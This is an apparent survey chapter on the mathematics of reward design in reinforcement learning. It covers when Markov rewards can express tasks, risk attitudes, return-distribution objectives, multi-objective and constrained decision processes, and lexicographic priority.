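An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for finding an optimal policy by linear programming when all parameters are rational, with a running time that depends on the description length of the decision process. In reward design, the input also includes the task, and the list of policies or comparisons can be far longer than the description of the environment. A full ranking of the policies in the grid has 262,144 entries, although the grid has only eleven open cells. An environment with 30 states and two actions has over a billion deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues say that the running time of the linear program for a policy ordering grows as the cube of the number of comparisons,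 which can be exponential in the number of states.

The theorem is therefore useful when Alice can state her task in a short list, but many simple rules need a long one. "Never take the forbidden action" allows 2³⁰ policies if each of 30 states has two permitted actions and one forbidden one. Penalizing every forbidden action is an obvious solution, but we find it by looking at the structure of the rule. An algorithm that had to read the whole list would be far too slow. The theorem does not guarantee a fast algorithm for compact task descriptions in general.

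### A certificate of failure

When no reward exists, linear programming also supplies a proof that anyone can check. Let dᵢ be the occupancy measure of the better policy minus that of the worse one in the i-th strict comparison, and let eⱼ be the difference between the two policies in the j-th tie. Choose weights λᵢ ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and any numbers μⱼ, positive or negative, and form the vector

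z = Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ + Σⱼ μⱼeⱼ.

Any reward that meets the constraints has R · dᵢ ≥ ε and R · eⱼ = 0, so R · z ≥ ε. Every entry of R is between −1 and 1, so R · z cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. Together,

ε ≤ R · z ≤ Σₖ |zₖ|.

Each choice of weights therefore gives an upper bound on the margin. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest of these bounds equals the largest achievable margin, which is zero exactly when some choice of weights makes z zero. So no reward expresses the task if and only if some weighted sum of the demanded differences in occupancy is zero, with no negative weight on any strict comparison and a positive weight on at least one of them. This result is related to Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about when systems of linear inequalities have solutions.

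For the separate-routes rule, we can put weight ½ on each of two comparisons, "lift out and ramp back beats lift both ways" and "ramp out and lift back beats ramp both ways". With entries in the order store-lift, store-ramp, ward-lift, ward-ramp, the two differences are (0, 0, −4.74, 4.74) and (0, 0, 4.74, −4.74), which cancel. The same method shows that the margin of 4.74 in the hospital's ordering is the largest possible. Equal weights on the comparisons of first place with second and second with third give z = (0, 0, −2.37, 2.37), whose absolute values add up to 4.74.

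For a set of acceptable policies, a certificate that no reward exists is a point shared by the two convex hulls in Miura's condition. This point corresponds to a pair of lotteries over policies. Under the task, every policy in one lottery ranks above the matching policy in the other, yet both lotteries give the same expected discounted visits.

Alice can also see from a certificate which of her comparisons conflict. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex combinations, a certificate needs at most one more comparison than the dimension of the occupancy polytope. In the grid, that means at most 28 comparisons, even if the task ranks every policy. To make the task expressible, Alice must drop at least one of the comparisons in the certificate, though other conflicts may remain.

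### Rewards with only a few possible values

The linear program allows any numbers as rewards. A designer might prefer simple scores, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Theorem 4.5 of Abel and colleagues shows that this restriction makes the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP.

Their proof translates a known hard puzzle into a policy ordering. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "at least one of these three variables is true" or "at least one of these three variables is false". In the environment for this puzzle, only the start state offers a choice. Each action leads at random to one of several final states, whose rewards are 0 or 1, so an action's value is proportional to the average reward of the final states it can reach. The ordering contains three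 kinds of comparison:

- Action a₀ leads to one final state and a₁ to another. Ranking a₁ above a₀ forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
- Every variable has two final states, for "true" and "false", and an action that leads to each with equal probability. Ranking this action strictly between a₀ and a₁ forces exactly one of the two states to have reward 1, which gives the variable a truth value.
- Every clause has an action that leads with equal probability to the three final states that would satisfy it. Ranking this action above a₀ forces at least one of them to have reward 1, so the clause holds.

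A reward function that expresses the ordering exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution. If rewards can take any value, giving 0.5 to all the "true" and "false" states satisfies every comparison, even when the puzzle has no solution. The comparison used above for the "false" clauses corrects the one in the published proof, which imposes the wrong condition.

Abel and colleagues conclude that efficient reward design requires reward functions with infinitely many possible outputs, meaning that the designer must have infinitely many numbers to choose from. Any single reward function on a finite environment still uses at most one value per transition, and a linear program with rational data has a rational solution that a computer can write down exactly.

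### Experiments with random tasks

Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, starting from environments with four states and three actions. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from one another. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies differed more. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends probably depend on the particular environments.

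To control how much the policies differed, they chose a reference policy and built the others from it by tossing a weighted coin in each state and replacing the action with a random one on heads. The linking condition implies that a set of two policies is expressible only if the policies differ in at most one state. If the replacement is equally likely to be any of the three actions, 98 percent of two-policy sets should be expressible when the coin lands heads a tenth of the time, 59 percent when it is fair and 11 percent when it always lands heads.

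Set size has an even stronger effect. If every policy reaches every state, all sets of one policy are expressible under the equal version, but only 10 percent of sets of two and about 0.1 percent of sets of three are. The reported shares therefore depend heavily on how the sets are sampled, and the appendix gives two incompatible descriptions of the sampling, one with a default set size of two and one with a size drawn at random. The equal and range versions agree on every set of two policies, so the clear gap between them that Abel and colleagues report must come from larger sets.

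### Learning from a designed reward

Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm has built. They used the four-by-three grid again, but with a slippery floor, so that the agent moves at a right angle to its intended direction with probability 0.35. The two acceptable policies avoid any risk of slipping into the fire. In cells next to the fire, the agent aims at a right angle to the safe direction of travel and waits for a slip to carry it onward.

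The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Abel and colleagues trained it for 250 episodes of 10 steps each and repeated the experiment 50 times. After each episode, they measured how closely the agent's policy matched the nearest acceptable policy in the states it would visit. With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the match leveled off slightly lower.

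This shows that a designed reward can be easy to learn from, but not that the usual reward is worse. The score measures agreement with the two policies used to build the designed reward, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the two rewards convey different objectives.

However, hand-picked rewards have problems in this grid. *Tiered Reward* (2022) reports a test of 1,000 random rewards in a version with lava instead of fire. All of them ranked the goal above ordinary cells and ordinary cells above lava, but 90.5 percent led to a Pareto-dominated policy, meaning that another policy was better in some respect and worse in none.

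A task can usually be expressed by many rewards, so a designer can choose one that helps the agent learn quickly. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses a linear program to find a reward that makes the desired action in every state better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, both at the true discount factor and at a lower one. Because the reward also works at the lower discount factor, the agent can find the right policy without looking as far ahead. In the grid, a random search found rewards that worked with a discount factor of about 0.55, while the linear program found one that worked with a discount factor of effectively zero. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for rewards that are non-zero in only a few important states but still give the agent informative feedback. Choosing those states is a discrete optimization problem.

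### Changing an existing reward

Often a designer already has a reward and only wants to stop certain behavior. For this problem, *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) requires every policy within ε of the best value to be admissible, but allows admissible policies to have low values. This one-sided condition is much easier to meet, and the workaround of rewarding just one of the two separate-routes policies satisfies it.

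A suitable reward exists whenever at least one policy is admissible, so the difficulty is finding the best reward. Banihashem and colleagues look for the smallest change to the original reward, but also weigh how well the resulting policy performs under the original. They measure the change by the straight-line distance between the two reward vectors.

If actions do not affect transitions, as with the cart, the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose the ward's original rewards are 2 for the lift and 0 for the ramp, and the hospital bans the lift there. With ε = 0.1, measured on returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the smallest change lowers the lift's reward to 0.89 and raises the ramp's to 1.11.

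In general environments, even approximating the minimum-cost change is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a certain factor of the minimum, and that factor grows almost as fast as the square root of |S| × |A|. Banihashem and colleagues attribute this to the number of admissible policies, which can be exponential when the designer lists admissible actions rather than policies. The polynomial-time theorem of Abel and colleagues is consistent with this result because its algorithm receives the policies as an explicit list and does not minimize the cost of a change.

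Banihashem and colleagues propose a local search as a practical alternative. It starts from the admissible policy that performs best under the original reward and estimates how much the reward must change to make that policy optimal. It then rules out one of the policy's actions at a time and keeps the resulting policy if it lowers a score that combines the size of this change with performance. In three small grid tests, the score stayed at 1.59 in one, fell from 14.96 to 3.82 in another, and fell from 9.46 to 7.92 in the third. In the third test, the new policy led to a less rewarding goal because making that route optimal required a smaller change to the reward.

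An agent may also break ties unexpectedly, perceive the rewards differently from the designer or fail to optimize perfectly. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* accounts for all three using a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

### Asking for comparisons one at a time

The algorithm for trajectory orderings needs all the comparisons in advance. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, ask for them one at a time. They assume that the reward of a trip is a weighted sum of a few measured quantities, such as its duration and cost, and look for the weights. If someone prefers one hypothetical trip to another, the weights must lie on one side of a plane. The method chooses the next pair of trips so that the new plane passes through a center of the remaining region, so each answer rules out a large part of it.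 The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities and logarithmically with the required precision.

This saves much work, but the method cannot show that a task is inexpressible. Each question splits the remaining region of weights so that some weights remain possible whichever answer the person gives. Some weighted sum therefore always fits the answers, even if none fits all of the person's preferences. Detecting such a mismatch would require asking questions whose answers are already implied by earlier answers. The quantities can also describe whole trips, as peak acceleration does, so the resulting reward need not be a sum of Markov rewards for individual steps.

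## Orderings over trajectories and attitudes to risk

A person who judges whole trajectories may care about the order in which things happen and about the risk of a bad outcome. Discounted sums of Markov rewards can express only a narrow range of either kind of preference.

### An early event cannot reverse a later preference

Suppose the hospital's cart starts a round with one delivery and then returns to a service bay, where it recharges (A) and disinfects itself (B). After a delivery to an ordinary ward (D), the hospital wants the cart to recharge first, because the battery is low. After a delivery to the isolation ward (C), it wants the cart to disinfect itself first, so that nobody at the charging point touches a contaminated cart. If each letter stands for one state-action pair, the hospital ranks

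- D, A, B above D, B, A
- C, B, A above C, A, B.

For a Markov reward, the first line requires

R(D) + γR(A) + γ²R(B) > R(D) + γR(B) + γ²R(A).

R(D) cancels, which leaves γ(1 − γ)(R(A) − R(B)) > 0, so R(A) must be greater than R(B). In the second line, R(C) cancels in the same way, so R(B) must be greater than R(A). No Markov reward satisfies both inequalities.

The same cancellation happens with any shared opening. If p is an opening of k steps and x and y are two ways to continue, then

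G(p, x) − G(p, y) = γᵏ (G(x) − G(y)).

The opening shrinks the difference but cannot change its sign, so the separate-routes rule is also inexpressible as a trajectory ordering.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call preferences *memoryless* if a shared past never affects the ranking of two futures. They find this reasonable in a Markovian world because a state that contains everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. In the isolation-ward example, one could accept this argument and say that a proper state would record the contamination. The argument is weaker for a rule such as "serve first whichever ward came last yesterday", because yesterday's order leaves no physical trace and matters only for fairness.

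Memoryless preferences can still conflict with a discounted sum. Suppose a designer ranks four two-step sequences, from best to worst, as AA, BA, AB, BB. The designer prefers step A to step B whatever came before, but wants the better step last when a sequence contains one of each. Ranking AA above AB requires R(A) > R(B). Ranking BA above AB requires R(B) > R(A), because a discounted sum is higher when the step with the larger reward comes first.

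### The same ranking implies the same attitude to risk

An ordering over trajectories does not seem to determine how much risk an agent should take to get a good trajectory. Skalse and Abate give the example of a policy that reliably achieves a return of 5 and another that achieves 11 or 0 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a designer might reasonably prefer the first.

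Economists model such caution by maximizing the expected value of f(outcome), where f is a concave function, meaning that its curve flattens as the outcome grows. The table shows the results for four standard choices of f in the example.

| Attitude | f(G) | Sure 5 | Even chance of 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | G | 5 | 5.5 |
| Exponential | −e^(−0.1G) | −0.61 | −0.67 |
| Power | √G | 2.24 | 1.66 |
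| Logarithmic | ln G | 1.61 | −∞ |
| Quadratic | G − 0.04G² | 4 | 3.08 |

All four make the sure 5 better. If a designer could find a second Markov reward whose return on every trajectory equals f of the original return, any ordinary learning algorithm would learn cautious behavior from it without modification.

Skalse and Abate prove that two Markov rewards, R₁ and R₂, with the same states, actions and discount factor γ ≥ 0.5 cannot rank trajectories the same way but differ in their attitude to risk. Their Theorem 2 states that if the returns G₁ and G₂ rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs the same way, then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some number a and some positive number b. This positive affine map changes only the unit and zero point of the scale, so it doesn't affect which of two gambles has the higher expected return.

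A simplified version of the argument uses three state-action pairs with rewards 11, 5 and 0. At γ = 0.9, earning 5 forever returns 50. A sequence of 11s and 0s also returns 50 if the 11s have 4.545 of the total discounted weight of 10. Such a sequence exists because, for γ ≥ 0.5, sums of selected powers of γ reach every value from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), much as binary digits can represent every number. A second reward with the same ranking must also give these two sequences equal returns, so its middle reward must lie exactly 5/11 of the way from its lowest to its highest. The same reasoning fixes the reward of every other pair.

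A cautious designer who prefers 5 forever to a coin flip between 11 forever and 0 forever can't use those numbers as rewards, because 5 is less than half of 11. The reward for the middle outcome must be more than halfway from the lowest reward to the highest.

The exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic cases follow as corollaries. Each function rises with the return over the relevant range, so a reward with G₂ = f(G₁) would rank trajectories exactly as R₁ does. By the theorem, f would then have to be a straight line over all achievable returns, and none of the four is. Requiring only that the new reward rank gambles as f does would not help. Abel and Ho recall the classical result that a utility function representing preferences over gambles is unique up to an affine map, so G₂ would still have to equal f(G₁) up to such a map.

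Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on γ. It needs some condition, because at γ = 0.1 all later steps together can change the return by at most 1.22, so the first step at which two sequences differ decides which is better. Raising the middle reward from 5 to 7 then doesn't change the ranking of sequences, but it makes the sure option better than the coin flip. The exact threshold is 1/3. Down to that value, one can still construct the necessary ties by comparing two mixed sequences instead of a mixed one with a constant one. Below it, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a ranking that stays the same when the middle reward changes slightly. Designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more, so this matters little in practice.

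### Why caution depends on what the agent already has

Skalse and Abate's intuition for the theorem is that a Markov reward always has an optimal stationary policy, whereas a cautious agent's best choice may depend on how much reward it has collected so far. If f is the square root and there is no discounting, an agent with nothing yet should take the sure 5, as in the table. An agent that already has 20 should gamble, because the sure 5 gives √25 = 5 and the gamble gives an average of (√31 + √20)/2 ≈ 5.02. The reward already collected reverses the ranking of the two options, which cannot happen when the agent maximizes the expected sum of Markov rewards.

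The exponential function is an exception. If the agent has already collected c, then −e^(−0.1(c + G)) equals e^(−0.1c) times −e^(−0.1G). The rewards already collected only scale the value of both options by the same positive number, so they don't affect the choice. Without discounting, the agent can therefore ignore what it has collected, but its objective still isn't a sum of rewards, because each step multiplies the value of what follows. With discounting, the choice depends on time, because gains after t steps count for only γᵗ as much in the total. The agent is therefore less cautious about the same gamble later on.

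Theorem 2 covers every conceivable sequence of state-action pairs, but most environments rule out many of them. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and rewards stop at the leaves, G₂ can be any function f of G₁. Because the state determines how much reward the agent has already collected, the designer can reward each step with the resulting increase in f. If f is the square root, a gain of 5 at the start yields a reward of √5 = 2.24, while the same gain after the agent has collected 20 yields √25 − √20 = 0.53.

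They reply that such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and that it would not produce the same behavior in other environments. The reply is sound. If someone rearranges the tree so that the agent collects 20 before it reaches the choice at the old root, the old rewards still lead it to take the guaranteed 5, although it should now gamble.

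### What dynamic programming can optimize exactly

A designer could instead keep the reward and change what the algorithm maximizes. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole probability distribution of the return in each state, so an algorithm could in principle choose actions by any feature of that distribution. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied which features this works for in environments with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their algorithm works backward from the last step and, in each state, keeps the action whose return distribution scores best on the chosen feature.

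They prove that only one family of continuous scores leads to an optimal policy in every such environment:

U(λ) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where λ is any real number and λ = 0 stands for the ordinary mean. A negative λ gives caution and a positive one gives risk-seeking. Any increasing function of such a score works too, since it selects the same policies. "Continuous" here refers to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. With λ = −0.1, the sure 5 scores 5 and the gamble scores 4.06. If the agent already has 20, both scores rise by exactly 20.

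Two requirements drive the proof:

- **Independence.** If one distribution scores higher than another, mixing both with the same third distribution must not reverse the order. Random transitions create such mixtures.
- **Translation.** Adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse the order either, because the algorithm chooses later actions without knowing what the agent earned before.

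Ranking options by a quantile violates the independence requirement. By the median, a 60 percent chance of 11 (and otherwise 0) beats a sure 5. If each option is then given a 30 percent chance of ending in 0 instead, the medians become 0 and 5, and the order reverses.

By the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous score that meets the independence requirement ranks distributions by the expected value of some function f. The translation requirement then determines the shape of f. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and h. The equivalence must survive adding any x to all the outcomes, so

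½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). Apart from constants, the only solutions are straight lines and exponentials.

The algorithm had the complete distributions, so it discarded no information about the future. The limit arises because it chooses actions without information about the past. With discounting, the order must also stay the same when every outcome is multiplied by γ. Marthe and colleagues note that exponential scores do not meet this condition, which leaves only the mean.

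### Adding the running total to the state

The missing information is a single number. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add it to the state and call it the *stock*, developing an idea that Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. The stock starts at a chosen value c₀ and changes with each reward:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁) / γ.

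Dividing by γ keeps the total in the units of the current step. At every time t, the stock plus the return still to come equals (c₀ + G)/γᵗ, where G is the return from the start. The agent can therefore influence the final total by choosing actions based only on its state and its stock.

The initial stock can also serve as an instruction. Suppose each apple is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the objective is to bring the stock plus the rewards as close to zero as possible. An agent that starts with a stock of −3 should then collect exactly three apples. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the video game Pong and used the stock to make it reach various specified scores.

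For many functions f, tracking the stock also lets an ordinary reward express the objective. Without discounting, the designer can reward each step with f(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ), and these rewards add up to the change in f over the whole run. In the square-root example, a gain of 5 earns 2.24 at a stock of 0 and 0.53 at a stock of 20, as in the tree. Unlike with the tree reward, the designer doesn't need to know the transitions, so this reward carries over to other environments and avoids Skalse and Abate's objection. It is Markov in the state and stock together, but not in the state alone.

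With discounting, the construction works only for some functions. Ávila Pires and colleagues give these conditions for distributional dynamic programming with stock:

- In every setting, the objective must be *indifferent to mixtures*. If one set of return distributions is at least as good as another from every combination of state and stock, it must stay so when chance picks the combination. Every expected value of a function f passes.
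- With discounting, the objective must also be *indifferent to γ*: multiplying all outcomes by γ must not reverse a ranking. For an expected value of f, this requires f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0) for some α above 0 and at most 1.
- With discounting and no limit on the number of steps, their guarantee also requires the objective to be *Lipschitz*, meaning that its value changes at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance.

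They prove that the two indifference conditions are necessary, but leave open whether the Lipschitz condition is also necessary. The table applies the conditions to several functions of the final total x.

| f(x) | Fixed number of steps, γ = 1 | Fixed number of steps, γ < 1 | Unlimited steps, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, −\|x\| or min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| √x or −x² | Yes | Yes | Not known |
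| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −e^(−0.1x) | Yes | No | No |

The third row fails with unlimited steps because of procrastination. Suppose an agent can either collect 1 and stop or wait a step and choose again, and cares only about the probability of ending above zero. If it assumes that it will act well from the next step on, waiting doesn't lower that probability, so it can wait forever and never collect anything.

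A popular measure of risk needs one more step. The *conditional value-at-risk* at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of cases. At τ = 0.5, it is 5 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble. The measure is not indifferent to mixtures, so the algorithm cannot optimize it directly. Bäuerle and Ott showed that its best achievable value equals the maximum over c₀ of

−c₀ + (1/τ) max E[min(c₀ + G, 0)],

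where the inner maximum runs over policies. The function min(x, 0) meets all three conditions, so one can solve the inner problem for every initial stock at once and then search for the best c₀. For the sure option, c₀ = −5 gives 5, as it should.

Computation is a larger problem, since the stock adds a continuous dimension to the state. Marthe and colleagues mention the same technique and note that the resulting algorithms are much more computationally demanding in practice.

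Even with the stock in the state, some objectives that dynamic programming can optimize have no equivalent reward. One such objective assigns 1 to a policy if its total is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, so a small chance of a loss is as bad as a large one. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this objective is indifferent to mixtures, so their algorithm can optimize it when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. But it is not the expected value of any function of the total, and they prove that no reward on the state and stock can reproduce such an objective.

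## Several objectives and constraints

A hospital may want its cart to be fast, hygienic and quiet, and these aims can conflict. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each aim its own Markov reward, R₁ to Rₖ, so every policy has k start-state values, J₁ to Jₖ. A *multi-objective task* is a rule that produces a total ranking of policies from these values. Skalse and Abate put no further condition on the rule, so a policy that does better on every reward need not rank higher.

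Their Theorem 1 establishes when one Markov reward can replace the whole list. If any Markov reward reproduces the ranking of all stationary policies, including randomized ones, then some fixed weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ reproduces it too. A designer therefore only has to look for weights, because if none work, no other Markov reward will. The theorem assumes that all the rewards share one discount factor. If the discount factors differ, even a plain sum of returns can be impossible to express with a Markov reward.

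### Why only weighted sums work

The proof uses the polytope of occupancy measures. Suppose a reward R reproduces the ranking. The rule uses only J₁ to Jₖ, so two policies with the same k values tie, and they must have the same value under R.

Now take a policy that gives every action some probability, which places it in the interior of the polytope. Move its occupancy measure a short way in a direction d that changes none of the k values, so that Rᵢ · d = 0 for every i. The new point still belongs to some policy, and that policy ties with the old one, so R · d = 0 as well. Hence R ignores every direction that all the component rewards ignore. By a standard fact of linear algebra, R must then be a weighted sum of R₁ to Rₖ, apart from terms that make no difference between policies. (The published proof starts from an arbitrary policy, but a step from a corner could leave the polytope.)

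Skalse and Abate compare this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi considered a group that maximizes an expected utility, as does each of its members. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. In Theorem 1, the component rewards correspond to the members and the single reward to the group. Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. But an environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies generate only some of the possible lotteries. Harsanyi's theorem can fail under those conditions, so Theorem 1 needs its own proof.

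Both results assume that the combined preference is itself an expected utility. A designer who cares about balance between the aims, and not just their weighted total, has a reason to reject that assumption.

### Four rules for combining rewards

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four common rules. The table gives the special cases in which a Markov reward can express each rule. Two rewards are "alike" if they rank all policies the same way.

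| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a Markov reward expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic priority | By J₁, with ties broken by J₂, then J₃ and so on | Any two rewards that distinguish between policies rank them alike or in exactly opposite ways |
| Best worst case | By the smallest of J₁ to Jₖ | One reward gives the smallest value for every policy, or all the rewards rank policies alike |
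| Thresholds met | By the number of rewards with Jᵢ ≥ cᵢ | For each threshold, either all policies meet it or none does |
| One reward subject to another | By J₁ below a threshold c, and by J₂ among policies with J₁ ≥ c | All policies have J₁ ≥ c, all have J₁ < c, or the two rewards rank policies alike |

Two entries differ slightly from the published corollaries. For the best worst case, Skalse and Abate overlook rewards that rank policies the same way, such as a pair with J₂ = 2J₁. For the last rule, they also count the case where the highest J₁ equals c, but several policies may then reach c and still differ in J₂.

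The threshold rule fails because it ranks policies by how many of k thresholds they meet, which gives at most k + 1 levels. A Markov reward ranks policies either all equal or on infinitely many levels, because an agent can randomize to achieve every value between the lowest and the highest that the reward allows.

A Markov reward can't express the best-worst-case rule because the rule favors compromise. Suppose a cart can serve either of two wards at each step, and J₁ and J₂ measure the service each ward gets. The rule ranks an even split above serving only one ward, which leaves the other with nothing. As with rock, paper and scissors, no Markov reward can rank the even mixture above every policy it mixes.

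### A limit on average cost

The last rule in the table is close to a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximizes one expected return while keeping others within limits. Many practical problems have this form, such as minimizing a robot's operating cost while maintaining a given success rate.

A minimal example is an environment with one state and two actions. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1. The average cost, meaning the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ, may not exceed 0.3. An agent that chooses the risky action with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p, so the best choice is p = 0.3.

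The usual way to turn a constraint into a reward is to subtract a penalty λ for each unit of cost. The average value is then p − λp = p(1 − λ).

- If λ is below 1, the agent should always take the risk.
- If λ is above 1, it should never take the risk.
- If λ is exactly 1, every policy is worth 0.

The only penalty that makes p = 0.3 optimal therefore makes every policy optimal, including the one that always takes the risk. No other Markov reward can make p = 0.3 optimal without doing the same, because with one state and two actions the value is always a linear function of p.

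Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that choosing the right penalty solves a constrained problem. The correct policy is optimal for the penalized problem, but so are other policies that may violate the constraint. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints on value. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, treat constrained problems as one case of a wider class of problems with convex objectives that no stationary reward captures.

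Bowling and colleagues use the same example, in a slightly larger environment, to show that a constraint breaks two of the axioms of rational preference behind expected utility.

- *Independence* fails because mixing in a third option can reverse the order of two others. Always playing safe is better than always taking the risk, which breaks the limit. Now mix each option with safe play, giving the original option a weight of 20 percent. Always playing safe still earns 0, but the other mixture has a cost of 0.2, respects the limit and earns 0.2, so the order reverses.
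- *Continuity* requires that some mixture of the best and worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the best is p = 0.3, the middle is p = 0 and the worst is p = 1. Adding any amount of the worst option to the best one breaks the limit, so the mixture drops from better than the middle option to worse without ever equaling it.

Constrained problems are still tractable because expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best policy. Szepesvári also proves that the agent needs no memory. If a policy that uses the history has occupancy measure ρ, the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b) has the same occupancy measure. Randomizing is therefore enough for the best-worst-case rule, which uses only expected returns. This corrects Skalse and Abate's intuition that the agent may have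 to remember which reward it has collected less of. With n constraints, the agent never needs to randomize in more than n states.

However, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary decision process always has one stationary policy that is optimal from every start. In one of Szepesvári's examples, the agent must stay in the left-hand state with probability at least one third if it starts there 60 percent of the time, and at least three quarters if it starts there 80 percent of the time.

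Ordinary learning algorithms are still useful if the penalty keeps changing. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent has room to spare. Meanwhile, the agent gradually improves its policy for the current penalty. Szepesvári simulated this on a one-state problem with two actions. When the penalty adapted faster than the policy, the policy settled at the right probability, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy adapted faster, it kept swinging between the two actions. His example supports part of the case for studying single rewards, since methods developed for them carry over, although here the reward has to change during learning.

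### Vector rewards with lower bounds

Constraints can also express tasks that don't involve costs. Miura gives the agent a vector of rewards and a lower bound for each entry, and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets every bound, with no objective to maximize.

Two rewards are enough to express the separate-routes rule. Each use of the ramp earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the lift earns 0 on both. If the discounted returns must be at least 2 on the first reward and −8 on the second, the discounted number of ramp trips must lie between 2 and 8. Taking the lift both ways gives 0 and taking the ramp both ways gives 10, so both policies fail. The two acceptable policies give 4.74 and 5.26, so both pass.

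Miura proves that this works for every set of acceptable deterministic policies, unless a good and a bad policy have the same occupancy measure. A corner of the polytope is never a weighted average of other points, so one flat cut can separate any bad policy from all the good ones. Each cut is one reward with its bound, so the designer needs at most as many rewards as there are bad policies. One reward can often exclude many bad policies, but in the grid with the fire this upper limit exceeds 250,000.

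If several policies meet all the bounds, so does any policy whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs. For example, a cart that flips a fair coin at each end makes 5 discounted ramp trips and passes the test, although it uses the same route both ways half the time. According to Miura's general condition, suitable bounds exist if and only if no bad policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of those of the good policies. So if the coin-flipping cart is on the list of bad policies, no set of bounds can exclude it and still admit all the good ones.

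Szepesvári shows that if the policy must be deterministic, deciding whether any policy meets a set of bounds is NP-hard. His proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through a network can visit each of its N nodes exactly once. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the start node, and two bounds force its value to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ). A deterministic policy achieves this value only if it returns to the start every N steps, and so visits every other node once in between.

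### Lexicographic priority and randomized policies

Whether a Markov reward can express lexicographic priority depends on which policies the designer compares. Suppose the hospital puts hygiene first and speed second. Each trip back from the ward by the ramp earns 1 for hygiene, and each use of the lift earns 1 for speed.

| Policy | Hygiene, J₁ | Speed, J₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lift out, ramp back | 4.74 | 5.26 |
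| Ramp both ways | 4.74 | 0 |
| Lift both ways | 0 | 10 |
| Ramp out, lift back | 0 | 4.74 |

The table lists the policies in lexicographic order. The single reward R₁ + wR₂ gives the same order for any positive w below 0.474, because w times the largest difference in speed, 10, is then less than the smallest difference in hygiene, 4.74. The same method works for any finite list of policies.

If policies can be randomized, there is no smallest difference in hygiene between them. At w = 0.1, a cart that takes the ramp both ways scores 4.74. A cart that takes the lift out and uses the ramp for nine return trips in ten scores 4.26 for hygiene and 0.57 for speed, a total of 4.84. The second cart therefore gets the higher weighted reward, although it is less hygienic. With a smaller w, the same problem arises for carts that break the hygiene rule less often.

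This failure is milder than the one in the constrained example, because a small enough weight still makes exactly the lexicographically best policies optimal, even when randomized policies are allowed. Only the ranking of the other policies is wrong. Choosing the weight is difficult in practice because, as Skalse and Abate note, it requires knowing in advance what values policies can achieve. When the smallest difference in the main objective is tiny, the weight must be tiny too, and the second objective may then have little effect on a learner with noisy estimates.

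### Decision processes that put safety first

A designer can instead keep the vector and let the agent compare its entries in order. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy the usual axioms except continuity correspond to vectors of expected utilities compared in this way. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends his result to sequences of events, assuming that preferences are memoryless.

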